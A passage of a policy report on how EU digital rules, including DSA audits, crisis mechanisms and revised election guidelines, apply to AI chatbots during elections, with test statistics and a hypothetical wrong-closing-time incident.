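As safeguards, the EU bans related consulting work, requires the audit report to include the contract between company and auditor as an annex, and requires the auditor to explain its methods and sample sizes. The auditor also checks the previous year's audit. If the same firm did both audits, it must explain how it stayed objective.

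That last safeguard is weak, because most audit firms end up checking their own work. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits by December 2025, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). In the first round, FTI had given X negative opinions, including on risk assessment and mitigation. X replaced FTI with BDO, and the negative conclusions disappeared at about the time the Commission fined the company.

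X may have fixed some problems between the two audits, and there is no evidence that it switched auditors to get a softer report. AliExpress also changed auditors, and its 2026 auditor, FTI, was openly critical. But a company that can drop a critical auditor has some power over the next one, even if it never uses that power. A regulator could remove that power by appointing the auditor itself and having the company pay.

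A less obvious problem than the fee is that the company supplies the benchmarks on which the auditor bases its criteria. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the disclosure of these benchmarks as a useful feature of the first reports, but disclosure doesn't make a weak benchmark stronger. If a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark needs improvement, the conclusion should be "positive with comments".

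Suppose a chatbot provider decides that up to 2% of its answers about voting can be wrong, and the auditor finds that 1.5% are. The auditor might consider 2% far too high and still have to record compliance. The rules for auditing Article 35 give the auditor more discretion, because the auditor must also judge whether the company's measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. An auditor of ChatGPT should use that discretion. The auditor would also be one of the first outsiders to judge whether OpenAI was right to include the chat function in its risk assessment or leave it out.

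### What changes when the system writes text

The delegated regulation mentions chat functions based on large language models and suggests studying their logs and testing them in simulated environments. It does not explain how to measure failures in a system that may answer the same question differently each time.

Two auditors can check the same product listing in an online shop, but they may get different answers from the same chatbot. A chatbot generates text partly at random, so it may give the right polling date nine times and the wrong one the tenth. Its answers also depend on what the user said earlier in the conversation, and the company may replace the model a few months after the auditor tests it.

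Because a chatbot's answers vary randomly, an auditor has to estimate how often it fails. Suppose the auditor asks 300 independent questions about voting and finds no wrong answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. If users ask 5 million such questions during a campaign, a 1% failure rate would mean 50,000 wrong answers.

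To show that the rate is no higher than some smaller figure, the auditor needs more prompts:

prompts needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − highest failure rate to be ruled in)

For a limit of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 prompts without a failure. If the auditor finds one failure, the same claim requires about 4,740 prompts. Reaching 0.1% separately in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 72,000 prompts. At two minutes per answer, a person would need 2,400 hours to check them. Another AI model could check them much faster, but if it makes the same factual errors as the chatbot, it will mark those wrong answers as correct.

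The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Rewording one question 300 times breaks this assumption, because a chatbot that gets a date wrong in one version will probably get it wrong in all of them. Long conversations cause the same problem. If the answers within each conversation are either all right or all wrong, 300 answers from ten conversations amount to ten tests. Finding no failures in ten tests is compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

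An auditor's prompts may also differ from what users ask. Auditors tend to write plain questions, while users misspell names, mix languages and start from false assumptions. In an invented example, 90% of users' questions are plain, and a chatbot gets 0.1% of them wrong. The other 10% contain a false assumption, such as that people can vote by text message, and the chatbot accepts the assumption in 5% of those. The overall failure rate is 0.59%. An auditor who asks only 300 plain questions has a 74% chance of finding no failures, and never tests the questions with false assumptions, which cause most of the errors.

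Drawing test questions at random from real conversations would solve much of this. The delegated regulation requires representative samples and mentions minors, vulnerable groups and personalised systems. Auditors should also deliberately try to make the chatbot fail, though these tests can only show that a failure is possible, not how common it is.

### What an auditor would need

A yearly audit looks back over many months, during which a chatbot may have run on several models. An auditor would need at least four things:

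- **Version records.** These would give the dates of each model, along with its standing instructions, filters and search settings, and any differences between countries.
- **Logs.** The auditor needs a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed, that shows which version answered and which web pages it used.
- **Test access.** The auditor should be able to run thousands of prompts on current and past versions with the settings that users have. Some tests should go through ordinary accounts, so that the company cannot treat them differently.
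- **Records of mitigation changes.** For each safeguard, these would show what the company changed, when and why, with test results from before and after.

The regulation gives auditors a right to most of this, including logs, test environments and documents about updates. They must also compare a risk before and after the company acted on it, which they can't do fully if the company has deleted the old version. OpenAI would have to keep past models in working order, or at least store enough logs to show how they behaved.

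Nobody can run 72,000 prompts after every small update. As a practical compromise, the company could run a fixed set of tests on each version, keep the results, and let the auditor repeat some of them. The auditor would save its large random samples for major changes and high-risk periods, such as the weeks before an election. The report should mention a faulty version even if it ran for only three weeks, because auditors must record temporary breaches too.

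With this evidence, an auditor could state that a certain version of the chatbot, in certain languages, gave wrong voting information in fewer than 0.1% of a representative sample of conversations. That would be useful, but no number of prompts could support a claim that the chatbot is safe in general.

### Researchers as a second check

Researchers can use data access under Article 40 of the DSA to study questions that an audit covers only briefly. The detailed rules for vetted researchers, who can request internal data, took effect on 29 October 2025. They set up a common process for requests through an online portal and provide for secure environments for sensitive data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that researchers at non-profit organisations can get public data without vetting.

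Vetted researchers studying a chatbot could ask for a sample of election questions and answers in five languages and work out how often each kind of question leads to an error. The next auditor could use their published results to design a better sample, since the delegated regulation lets auditors draw on such research. The company doesn't pay the researchers and cannot replace them, but they choose their own topics, so they may leave important risks unexamined.

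There is little evidence yet on how well vetted researcher access works. No service received a negative conclusion on Article 40 in the 2025 audits, but KPMG found that auditors had mostly checked policies and procedures, because no requests had arrived during the period. For public data, auditors reached no conclusion in 24% of cases. X was fined partly for blocking researchers, which shows that a company can have a formal process for granting access and still deny it in practice.

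### Outside checks on model developers

The Code of Practice usually requires outside testing before a model's release. This suits a fast-changing technology better than a yearly audit does, because the developer gets the results while it can still change its plans. But the evaluators look for severe dangers and would have little reason to check polling dates. Their results go mainly to the AI Office, whereas a DSA audit becomes public. A company with duties under both laws could give the evaluators and the auditors the same version records.

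Many developers have few internal checks that an outside auditor could use. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight "largely absent" from the twelve safety frameworks they scored. Seven got 0% for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role similar to a chief risk officer's. An auditor who found controls this weak at a designated service would have to rely much more on their own tests.

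From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of the developers covered by its SB 315. A yearly audit is a reasonable way to check whether a company follows its own safety procedures. It is less suited to judging models, since a developer may release and replace one between audits. California's auditor registry can make auditors easier to find, but it does not change who pays them, and somebody still has to check whether they ran enough tests.

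## What emergency powers and crisis protocols exist, and does an election trigger them?

The EU has four arrangements that work faster than a yearly audit, which is too slow to stop a false story that spreads three days before a vote. Only one of them, the crisis response mechanism in Article 36 of the DSA, lets the Commission impose emergency duties on a company, and an ordinary election does not trigger it.

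| Instrument | Legal basis | Who starts it | Does it bind? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response mechanism | Article 36 DSA | The Commission, after the Board recommends it | Yes, for the designated services that the decision names | Up to three months, plus an extension of up to three |
| Crisis protocol | Article 48 DSA | The Commission starts the drafting, and the protocol sets out how to activate it | No, but auditors check what a designated service has promised | As the protocol provides, and no longer than strictly necessary |
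| Incidents and crisis protocol | Not settled, though the Commission points to Article 48 | Not settled | Not in force, and voluntary if it follows Article 48 | Not settled |
| Rapid Response System | Code of Conduct on Disinformation | The code's signatories, for a particular election | No duty to remove what others flag | A limited period around the election |

The similarly named Rapid Alert System is a separate channel through which member states and EU institutions warn each other about disinformation campaigns, according to *European Democracy Shield*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Bressanelli, 2025). The EU's diplomatic service runs it.

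### Article 36, step by step

Lawmakers added the crisis response mechanism late, in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach*, the EU had by then banned the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik and obliged platforms to block their content. The final text of the DSA, published by the Council of the European Union (2022), sets out the following procedure:

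1. Extraordinary circumstances lead to "a serious threat to public security or public health" in the EU or significant parts of it. This is the act's definition of a crisis.
2. The Board votes on whether to recommend action, within 48 hours of a request from its chair. Each member state has one vote, and a simple majority is enough. The Commission chairs the Board but cannot vote.
3. If the Board recommends action, the Commission may adopt a decision addressed to one or more designated services.
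4. Each company assesses whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, or is likely to. It takes measures to prevent or limit that contribution and reports to the Commission.
5. The Commission monitors the measures and updates the Board at least once a month. If it considers them ineffective or disproportionate, it can consult the Board and then order the company to review them.

The company chooses which measures to take. Recital 91 suggests changing moderation, algorithms or advertising, adding moderators, and promoting trusted information. The Commission could therefore order a search engine to deal with its part in spreading false evacuation notices, but Article 36 does not let it dictate which pages to delete.

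DSA Observatory expects the Commission to influence the choice anyway, because it can open a dialogue with the company and later demand a review. This seems likely, especially if the company is also under investigation for something else. It is less clear what the Commission could do if the company reviewed its measures and decided to keep them.

The actions the Commission requires must be strictly necessary, justified and proportionate, and the decision must give companies a reasonable time to carry them out. The actions can last at most three months. The Commission can extend this by up to three months if the Board recommends it, though it is unclear from the text whether it can do so more than once. The Commission must publish its decision and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, every year and three months after the crisis ends.

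If a threat appears ten days before a vote, and the Board takes two days, the Commission one and the company three, the measures start four days before polling day. Six days would be quick for 27 regulators, the Commission and a large company. A threat that appeared on the final weekend would probably leave too little time for Article 36 measures to start before the vote.

### Has the Commission used it?

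There is no known decision under Article 36. The DSA Observatory described the mechanism as untested in early 2023, and a later decision would be hard to miss because the Commission has to publish it.

The mechanism also could not work before 17 February 2024, because the Board did not yet exist. Until then the Commission relied on a non-binding recommendation to member states. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the recommendation referred them to an older voluntary arrangement, the EU Crisis Protocol, which covers online crises that stem from terrorist or violent extremist acts.

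Article 36 has not led to any known decision, even in response to the war that prompted lawmakers to write it. This could mean that the threshold is suitably high, or that the procedure is too cumbersome to be worth starting.

### Does an election count as a crisis?

An ordinary election is planned, so it is not an extraordinary circumstance, and it poses no threat to public security or public health. Article 34 lists electoral processes and public security as separate subjects for risk assessment. Article 36 covers only public security and public health, so damage to an election is not enough by itself to trigger it.

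Recital 91 gives armed conflicts, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples of what can cause a crisis. Election interference isn't among them, but the list is not exhaustive, so interference could qualify if it seriously threatened public security.

| What happens before a vote | Is it a crisis under Article 36? |
|---|---|
| A fake recording of a candidate reaches millions of people | No. It may change votes, but it does not threaten public security |
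| A chatbot gives 100,000 people the wrong polling date | No, for the same reason |
| Fake bomb warnings in the name of the police keep voters at home in several countries | Possibly, if there is a real danger of panic or disorder |
| An online campaign calls for attacks on election staff across the EU, and violence begins | Probably |

In the last case, the Commission could act before any violence occurred. Recital 91 mentions "emerging" conflicts, and Article 36 covers services that are likely to contribute to a threat, although the threat must already be serious.

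It must also affect the EU or "significant parts of it", a phrase the act does not define. An attack on a European Parliament election would meet this test more easily than one on a national election in Malta, which has about 0.1% of the EU's population. Malta could make the untested argument that interference with any national government affects the whole EU, because each one helps make EU law.

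The government holding the election cannot declare a crisis under Article 36. Its regulator has one vote on the Board, so if all 27 members vote, it needs 13 others to agree, and the Commission can still decline to act. This makes it harder for a government to use the mechanism against its opponents, but it also means a country under real attack depends on other countries' regulators and the Commission to recognise the danger.

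If the Board or the Commission decides there is no crisis, a designated service's ordinary duties on election risks still apply, and the Commission's election guidelines suggest how to meet them. Those duties therefore cover the first two cases in the table, although an ordinary investigation may take years.

Article 36 does not cover services below the designation threshold. If a chatbot with 20 million EU users produced fake bomb warnings, the Commission could use Article 36 only against the designated services where people shared them, not against the chatbot's provider.

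### What a crisis protocol may contain

Article 48 provides for crisis protocols, which are plans that companies and authorities agree in advance. The Board may recommend that the Commission start drafting one. The Commission then encourages designated services to help write, test and apply it, and can invite smaller platforms and search engines to join them. It involves national authorities as appropriate, and may also involve EU agencies and civil society groups. A protocol could therefore include the chatbot with 20 million users, if its provider agreed to join.

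The Commission must aim to include at least one of three measures in a protocol:

- prominent display of crisis information from national or EU authorities, or from other reliable bodies;
- a named contact at each company for crisis management;
- changes to the resources a company devotes to certain DSA duties, such as handling reports of illegal content, dealing with complaints and reducing systemic risks.

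Article 48 protocols are also only for extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health. DSA Observatory reads this as narrower than Article 36, because public security or health must already be affected, whereas a serious threat is enough under Article 36. Article 48 is otherwise wider, because the effect does not have to be serious or reach a significant part of the EU. A violent attack on one small country's election might therefore fit Article 48 more easily than Article 36.

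A protocol should define the circumstances it covers, each participant's role, and how to activate it. Its measures should last only as long as strictly necessary, though Article 48 sets no maximum. It should also include safeguards for fundamental rights, in particular freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Finally, it should set out a process for reporting publicly on the measures and their results after the crisis.

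The Commission only has to "aim to ensure" that a protocol sets these things out, which weakens the requirement. If a protocol fails to deal with a crisis or to protect rights, the Commission must ask the participants to revise it, but Article 48 does not give the Commission power to rewrite it.

Joining is voluntary, but a designated service that joins takes on some legal risk. Its yearly audit must check whether it kept its promises. DSA Observatory adds that a broken promise could count as a failure to reduce systemic risk under Article 35, which can lead to a fine. A cautious company might therefore make only vague promises, or none at all.

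### The unfinished incidents protocol

The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* plan, published on 12 November 2025, announced a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol". The Commission said it would prepare the protocol with the Board to help authorities coordinate and react quickly to large information operations, including those that cross borders. The protocol is meant to work alongside the EU's existing plan for responding to cyberattacks. Otherwise, two groups of officials would work separately on an operation that combined hacked election websites with false results on social media.

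Jahangir (2025), in *EU’s Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination with Tech Firms Over Enforcement*, gives election interference as an example of a use for the protocol and expects authorities to work directly with platforms. A footnote in the plan refers to Article 48 for the procedure, which creates a legal difficulty because Article 48 applies only in extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health, and most election interference falls short of that.

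The Commission could solve this with a two-level protocol. The crisis level would follow Article 48. The incident level would cover lesser events, such as a coordinated network of fake accounts, and would need another basis, perhaps a voluntary code under Article 45 or guidance under Article 35. Each level would need its own trigger, or officials might treat every incident as a crisis.

The protocol was still in development a year later, so nobody could yet activate it for an election. The European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services following its 21st meeting* (2026) reports that the Board discussed the protocol's development on 19 November 2026. It gives no completion date for the protocol, but says the revised election guidelines are expected before the end of the year.

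### How the Rapid Response System works

The Rapid Response System is the only one of the four instruments already used for ordinary elections. It belongs to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, whose signatories include online platforms, fact-checkers and civil society groups. The European Commission presents it as the code's main tool against threats to elections.

For a limited period around a vote, fact-checkers and civil society groups that take part can send urgent reports to participating platforms. A report can concern a single post, an account or a wider trend. The platform considers it under its own policies and can discuss it with the sender.

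Suppose a fact-checker finds a video claiming that Sunday's vote has moved to Monday. The fact-checker sends the link and the official date to the platform, which might remove the video, label it, show it to fewer people or leave it alone. Nobody has to declare a crisis first, and the report can skip the queue for ordinary user complaints.

The system lets fact-checkers reach the platform faster but gives them no power over its decision. It also depends on which companies take part, and Jahangir notes that several major signatories have left the code. She also cites a July 2025 study by the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, which found gaps in transparency, independent oversight and measurable results across the code's commitments.

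### Do these powers threaten free speech?

In April 2022, 38 civil society organisations objected to a draft of the crisis response mechanism. They warned that the Commission could "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency", with a vague definition of a crisis and no time limit. Lawmakers then added the requirement for a recommendation from the Board and the three-month limit. Defenders of the final text can also point out that the company chooses which measures to take and that the Commission must publish every decision.

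These changes answer much of the objection, but DSA Observatory still finds the definition too broad and worries that crisis measures could become routine. It also asks who decides which information is "reliable", and cites guidance from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, that states should not oblige platforms to carry specific content that the state considers in the public interest.

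The concern is greater during an election because the government may be competing in it. A ministry's notice about unemployment could help the governing party even if every figure is correct, whereas an independent electoral commission's notice about when and where to vote carries little political risk. An election protocol should therefore limit official notices to voting procedures and exclude policy disputes.

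According to Jahangir, criticism from US lawmakers that the EU's digital rules go too far helped shape the Democracy Shield, which avoids any suggestion of regulating content.

### Is voluntary coordination enough?

Other critics think the EU is doing too little. Quaritsch (2025), in *The European Democracy Shield*, counts about 50 actions in the plan, about 15 of which only promise new guidance or recommendations. She argues such soft measures suit people who want to cooperate, not actors who deliberately undermine democracy. She would put enforcement of existing law first and treat the new protocol as a useful addition.

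Jahangir also notes that when the Commission announced the plan, it had not concluded any DSA case against a very large platform, despite claims of election interference in Germany and Romania. None of its three fines since then was mainly about an election.

Bressanelli agrees that the Commission prefers non-binding instruments, but notes that the EU already has well-developed binding rules, which mainly need enforcing. People who want stronger action can cite those rules as a safeguard, but the rules work only if the Commission uses them, and it cannot finish an investigation during a short campaign.

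Quaritsch also doubts that disinformation deserves so much attention. She writes that research suggests a small share of social media users regularly consume most false sources, and that repeated warnings make people trust even reliable media less. A protocol that responded publicly to every minor falsehood could therefore do harm.

The two objections conflict, but a protocol could partly meet both by setting strict procedures and leaving decisions about content to the platforms. For example, it could require a platform to answer an urgent report within six hours, give reasons, and publish a log after the vote. The platform would still decide whether the reported post broke its rules or the law. The Commission could cite any missed deadline, and the public could see which authorities had asked for what.

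## What would an election protocol require of a chatbot provider?

Fact-checkers can report false posts through the Rapid Response System because they can see them, but the system would miss most of a chatbot's wrong answers, which appear in private conversations. The provider has to find these errors itself and correct them before people vote.

No EU law sets out an election protocol for chatbots. The closest thing is the Commission's election guidelines, which it issued in 2024 under Article 35(3) of the DSA and is now revising.

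### How well do chatbots handle elections?

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested four well-known chatbots before the general election of 29 October 2025. It compared their voting advice with that of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters with parties. The authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots put either PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. One chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA.

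The 56% alone does not prove bias, since it would be correct if 56% of the test voters agreed most with those two parties. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) gives stronger evidence in its finding that chatbots almost never suggested four parties, including the Christian Democrats, even when a voter's positions matched the party's perfectly.

The authority later ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok ahead of municipal elections. The chatbots systematically overlooked local parties, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections*. One likely reason is that small local parties publish little and get little press coverage. If so, even a better model would need better local sources to solve the problem. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament,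 a minister reported speaking to chatbot companies about their responsibility for protecting elections.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test, but on news instead of voting. Its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Journalists checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions such as what the Ukraine minerals deal was. According to ASIS International, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, which a BBC/EBU toolkit defines as something that could materially mislead the user. About 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information.

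Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because it handled sources badly (EBU, 2025). In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%, according to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*.

In July 2026 the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, published a study of ChatGPT and Gemini during that year's Hungarian election. The chatbots frequently gave "unreliable" and "inconsistent" guidance, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). The group wanted the EU to treat general-purpose AI systems as very large search engines. The Commission did this for ChatGPT six weeks later.

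The Dutch election test and the EBU study are more than a year old, so current models may do better. They also don't measure how often a chatbot gives the wrong polling date or closing time. Those questions are simpler than the ones in the EBU study, so its 45% figure can't be assumed to apply to them. A provider needs to measure its own error rate on these questions in each language.

A chatbot can also influence a vote by persuading people, even if it makes no factual errors. Experiments with volunteers can show that a model changes people's stated opinions, but they don't show how those people later vote. The volunteers talk to the model because a researcher asked them to, whereas many voters never discuss politics with a chatbot. The effect may also fade, and voters hear opposing arguments too.

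Suppose a chatbot raises support for a proposal by 4 percentage points among people who discuss the proposal with it. If 10% of voters use it this way and half of the effect fades by polling day, the chatbot adds 0.2 points to the proposal's overall support. That could still decide a very close referendum, but it is a twentieth of the initial shift among those users.

### The 2024 guidelines and the draft revision

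The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) already contain a section on generative AI. As far as is technically feasible, a designated service that people can use to create misleading content should:

- base its answers about elections on reliable sources where possible, such as electoral authorities, and make sure that its quotes and references match those sources;
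- warn users that it can make mistakes, and suggest where to check;
- test the system on election topics with its own staff and outside experts, then release it in stages;
- set targets for the accuracy of its election answers and keep monitoring them;
- filter out prompts that break its own rules on elections;
- show the sources behind a written answer where possible.

The guidelines apply to national elections and elections to the European Parliament. They also apply to local and regional elections and referendums if the provider's risk assessment finds a risk there. Given the second Dutch test, a chatbot provider would have trouble arguing that local elections carry no risk.

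In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for an urgent update (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026, *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance*), and the EU's national leaders later made a similar request. The Commission consulted on a draft from 10 to 23 November. The table compares the two versions. Its information on the draft comes from the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* and ABC Color's *Bruselas abre consulta sobre directrices contra 'deepfakes' e injerencia en elecciones* (2026).

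| Subject | 2024 guidelines | Draft of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | Reliable sources, warnings about errors | The same, and no use of entities under EU sanctions as sources |
| Timing | In place one to six months before the electoral period, and for at least one month after the election | In place one to six months before the vote, stronger in the last month, and for at least one month after |
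| Recommender systems | Regular assessment | A test for manipulation before every national election, and a record of changes in the six months before it |
| Deepfakes | Labels that stay on when users share the content | The same, and fast removal of illegal deepfakes of candidates |
| Candidates | Rules against impersonation | Dedicated channels to report threats, harassment and impersonation |
| Report after the vote | An internal review with no fixed deadline, and a public version | A report to the Commission and the national coordinator within 30 days, and a public version |

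Most of the draft concerns social networks. For a chatbot, the clearest additions are the rule on sanctioned sources and the 30-day deadline. A provider can easily block the website of a sanctioned Russian broadcaster, but the chatbot may still find the same article copied onto another site. The record of changes could matter even more if the Commission treats a chatbot's choice of sources as a recommender system, because an auditor could then find out whether an update shortly before the vote had changed the answers.

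The Commission describes the draft as content-neutral, with no request to delete lawful content. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Digital platforms called to chip in on EU pledges on AI usage* that the Commission is separately preparing guidance on how political actors use AI in elections.

### What legal weight do they have?

The guidelines are not binding, but they concern a binding provision, Article 35 of the DSA. Quaritsch (2026) explains in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?* that the guidelines set out what the Commission would expect as reasonable, proportionate and effective measures under that article. A provider that does not follow the 2024 version "must prove" that its own measures are equally effective, according to a Commission statement quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. If the Commission has doubts, it can ask for more information or open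 proceedings. ABC Color reports the same rule for the draft.

Article 35(3) only lets the Commission present best practices and recommend measures. So although "must prove" sounds as if the provider carries the whole burden of proof, a court would probably ask whether the provider had broken Article 35 itself. A provider that takes its own approach should still collect evidence before the campaign, because it cannot rerun the election later to compare that approach with the recommended measures.

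As of 4 December 2026, there was no report that the Commission had adopted the final text, although the Board expected it before the end of the year. The 2024 guidelines apply until the final text is adopted, as they did to the Spanish vote of 29 November, according to Europa Press' *Bruselas revisa medidas contra injerencias online en campañas electorales*. If the Commission meets that schedule, the new guidelines will be in place when ChatGPT's extra duties begin in January 2027.

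### A timeline for one election

The table turns the guidance into a plan for a chatbot provider, using a hypothetical vote in a member state on Sunday 3 October 2027. The guidelines recommend a dedicated team with local and language knowledge, but the division of work in the table is illustrative.

| When | What the provider does | Who acts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 April, or 3 September at the latest | Assesses the risks of this election, collects official voting information in every local language, tests the chatbot and rehearses an incident | Election team and outside testers, with information from the electoral authority | Risk assessment, test questions and results, list of contacts, log of changes to the model and search |
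| 3 September to 2 October | Tests voting answers every day, makes official links more prominent and limits updates that could affect election answers | Election team and engineers on call, with a senior manager for serious incidents | Daily error rates by language, the reason for each update, incident log |
| 3 October | Tests every hour and corrects errors at once | The same people, in contact with the electoral authority | Time of each alert and correction |
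| Until at least 3 November | Watches for false claims about the count and reviews its own performance | Election team | Internal review |
| By 2 November | Reports to the Commission and the national coordinator, and publishes a public version | Compliance staff and the senior manager | Both versions of the report |

The starting date depends on the provider's assessment of the election. A history of foreign interference in the country might justify the full six months, while a quiet local vote might justify only one month. The guidelines do not explicitly require daily tests or limits on updates, but without them a provider would struggle to show that it monitors accuracy continually.

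The report is due a day before the minimum period for the measures ends, so it may not cover a late dispute about the result. The provider could send an update if something important happens afterwards.

The 2024 guidelines also list figures for the review, such as response times and the reach of content that a service acted on. Some of these figures suit a social network better than a chatbot. A more useful chatbot report would give the number of questions users asked about voting, the error rate in each language, the time from the first wrong answer to its correction, and the share of affected users who saw the correction.

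### An invented incident: the wrong closing time

The country in this example has two official languages. This year it moved its polling stations' closing time from 21:00 to 20:00. At 18:30 on Thursday 30 September, the provider updates the chatbot's search function. In the less widely spoken language, the chatbot now gives priority to an old municipal web page that still lists 21:00.

At 08:00 on Friday, two days before the vote, the provider runs its daily test and finds the wrong poll closing time in 14 of 20 answers in the smaller language and in none of 20 in the larger one. Because the sample is small, the true error rate in the smaller language could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, but the result is enough to act on. The provider could not have relied on complaints, because voters who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

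A member of the election team who speaks the language checks the electoral authority's website and confirms the error at 08:20. People could lose their vote because of the error, and nobody can put that right after Sunday, so the team calls the senior manager on duty. The guidelines recommend involving senior leadership in incidents and rehearsing the procedure. Without a rehearsal, the team might spend the morning working out who can approve a change.

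At 09:00, before engineers have found the cause, the manager has the provider replace every generated answer about voting hours, in both languages, with the official times and a link to the electoral authority. By midday the engineers have traced the problem to the old page and reversed the update. They check the fix on real questions from that week, including indirect ones, such as whether someone who finishes work at 20:15 can still vote.

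At 09:30 the provider notifies the electoral authority, the national Digital Services Coordinator and the Commission. The coordinator can use the European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators*, a guide to its role in protecting elections. In the notice, the provider gives the wrong and correct times, the language, when the error began and what it has done so far. It says that the number of people affected is still unknown rather than waiting for an exact count, which would use up time in which the authority could put a reminder on local radio.

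The 2024 guidelines set no deadline in hours for such a notice. They limit these exchanges to information that helps the provider reduce risks or helps the authority do its job, and they recommend that both sides report on them publicly. A ministry should therefore not use this channel to ask for more favorable answers about the government's record.

The provider's logs show that 12,000 people asked about closing times in the smaller language while the error lasted. If 70% of them got the wrong answer, that is 8,400 people. The provider adds a correction to those conversations and shows it to the same users when they next open the chatbot. If half of them see it before the polls close, and 5% of the other 4,200 planned to vote between 20:00 and 21:00, about 210 people would arrive too late. That could decide a seat in a small constituency. The provider also can't reach people who used the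 chatbot without logging in, or friends whom users told the wrong time.

After the vote, the provider reviews its records. The error lasted 14 and a half hours, and nobody noticed it for the first 13 and a half. Faster detection would therefore have helped much more than faster correction. Hourly tests with night staff could have cut the total to about two hours, and a test in both languages before the update could have prevented the error. The provider describes the incident in its report of 2 November, and the next DSA auditor can check that account against the logs.

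### Refuse, link or cite?

A provider could avoid many errors by refusing all election questions. It could also send users to official sources, or let the chatbot answer and cite its sources.

| Option | Accuracy | Access to information | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No wrong answers, if the filter works | Worst, because users have to look elsewhere | Good only if the filter treats all parties alike |
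| Link to official sources | Best for voting procedures, if the source is up to date | Good for procedures, poor for comparing parties | Good, if the electoral authority is independent |
| Answer with citations | Depends on whether the answer matches the source | Best | Depends on which sources the chatbot picks |

The case for refusing is strongest for voting advice. Van der Burgt, a researcher at the Dutch authority, told Euronews that chatbots already decline to help people make improvised weapons, and that a similar mechanism should apply when someone asks which party to vote for. The voting tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas help Dutch voters choose a party better than chatbots do, so these voters lose little if a chatbot declines, though voters in a country without a good tool would lose more.

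Providers may also have a legal reason to decline to give voting advice. According to Euronews, researchers thought that giving such advice could make a chatbot a high-risk system under the AI Act. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that the high-risk rules will apply to standalone systems from December 2027, and that the Commission plans to adopt guidelines by the end of 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. The election category covers systems intended to influence elections, so a provider that blocks voting advice could more easily argue that its chatbot has no such purpose.

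Refusing every election question is much harder to justify. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot how to vote. If it answers with citations and gets 1% wrong, it misleads 10,000 people. If it refuses and 3% give up looking, 30,000 go without the information. Wrong information may do more harm than none, because the user stops looking, but it would have to do three times as much harm per person for refusal to be no worse. A provider that chose to refuse would need figures like these to convince the Commission that refusing worked as well as the recommended approach.

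Citations help less than they seem to. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all invented plausible links to nonexistent pages, according to heise online. Even a real link can lead to a page that does not support the answer, and many users never open it. The provider should therefore check a sample of answers against their sources. The 2024 guidelines effectively call for this by requiring accurate references.

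The chatbot should answer questions about dates, places and closing times with the electoral authority's own wording and a link, as the provider did in the invented incident. It can answer questions about a party's policy on, say, housing with citations to the party's programme and independent reporting. If the user asks which party to choose, it should decline to pick one, offer to explain the differences and point to a voting tool where one exists.

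The provider would also need to check that this approach treats parties equally. It could ask the same 50 questions about every party on the ballot and compare the refusals, errors and sources. If the chatbot refused 2% of the questions about large parties and 12% of those about small ones, the filter would favour the large parties, even if every answer the chatbot gave was correct. The provider would have time to fix this six months before the vote, but a hurried change in the last week could easily cause new errors.

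## How have these arrangements performed in elections since 2024?

No standalone chatbot has yet been subject to the DSA's extra duties during an EU election, so most of the evidence comes from social networks. It is fairly detailed for Romania, Germany and Spain, but limited for Poland and Hungary.

| Vote | Main DSA steps | When | Known part of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 24 November 2024 | Formal proceedings against TikTok | 23 days after the first round | Not prominent in accounts of the campaign |
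| Germany, 23 February 2025 | Orders to X, a round table and a stress test | 37, 30 and 23 days before | A concern, but nobody measured it |
| Poland, May 2025 | Cases already open against X, Meta and TikTok | Before the campaign | Unclear |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Rapid Response System | Less than a month before | Chatbots gave inconsistent voting guidance |
| Spain, 29 November 2026 | Rapid Response System and a round table | 27 and about 25 days before | Altered videos, and chatbots that recommended parties |

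### Romania, November 2024

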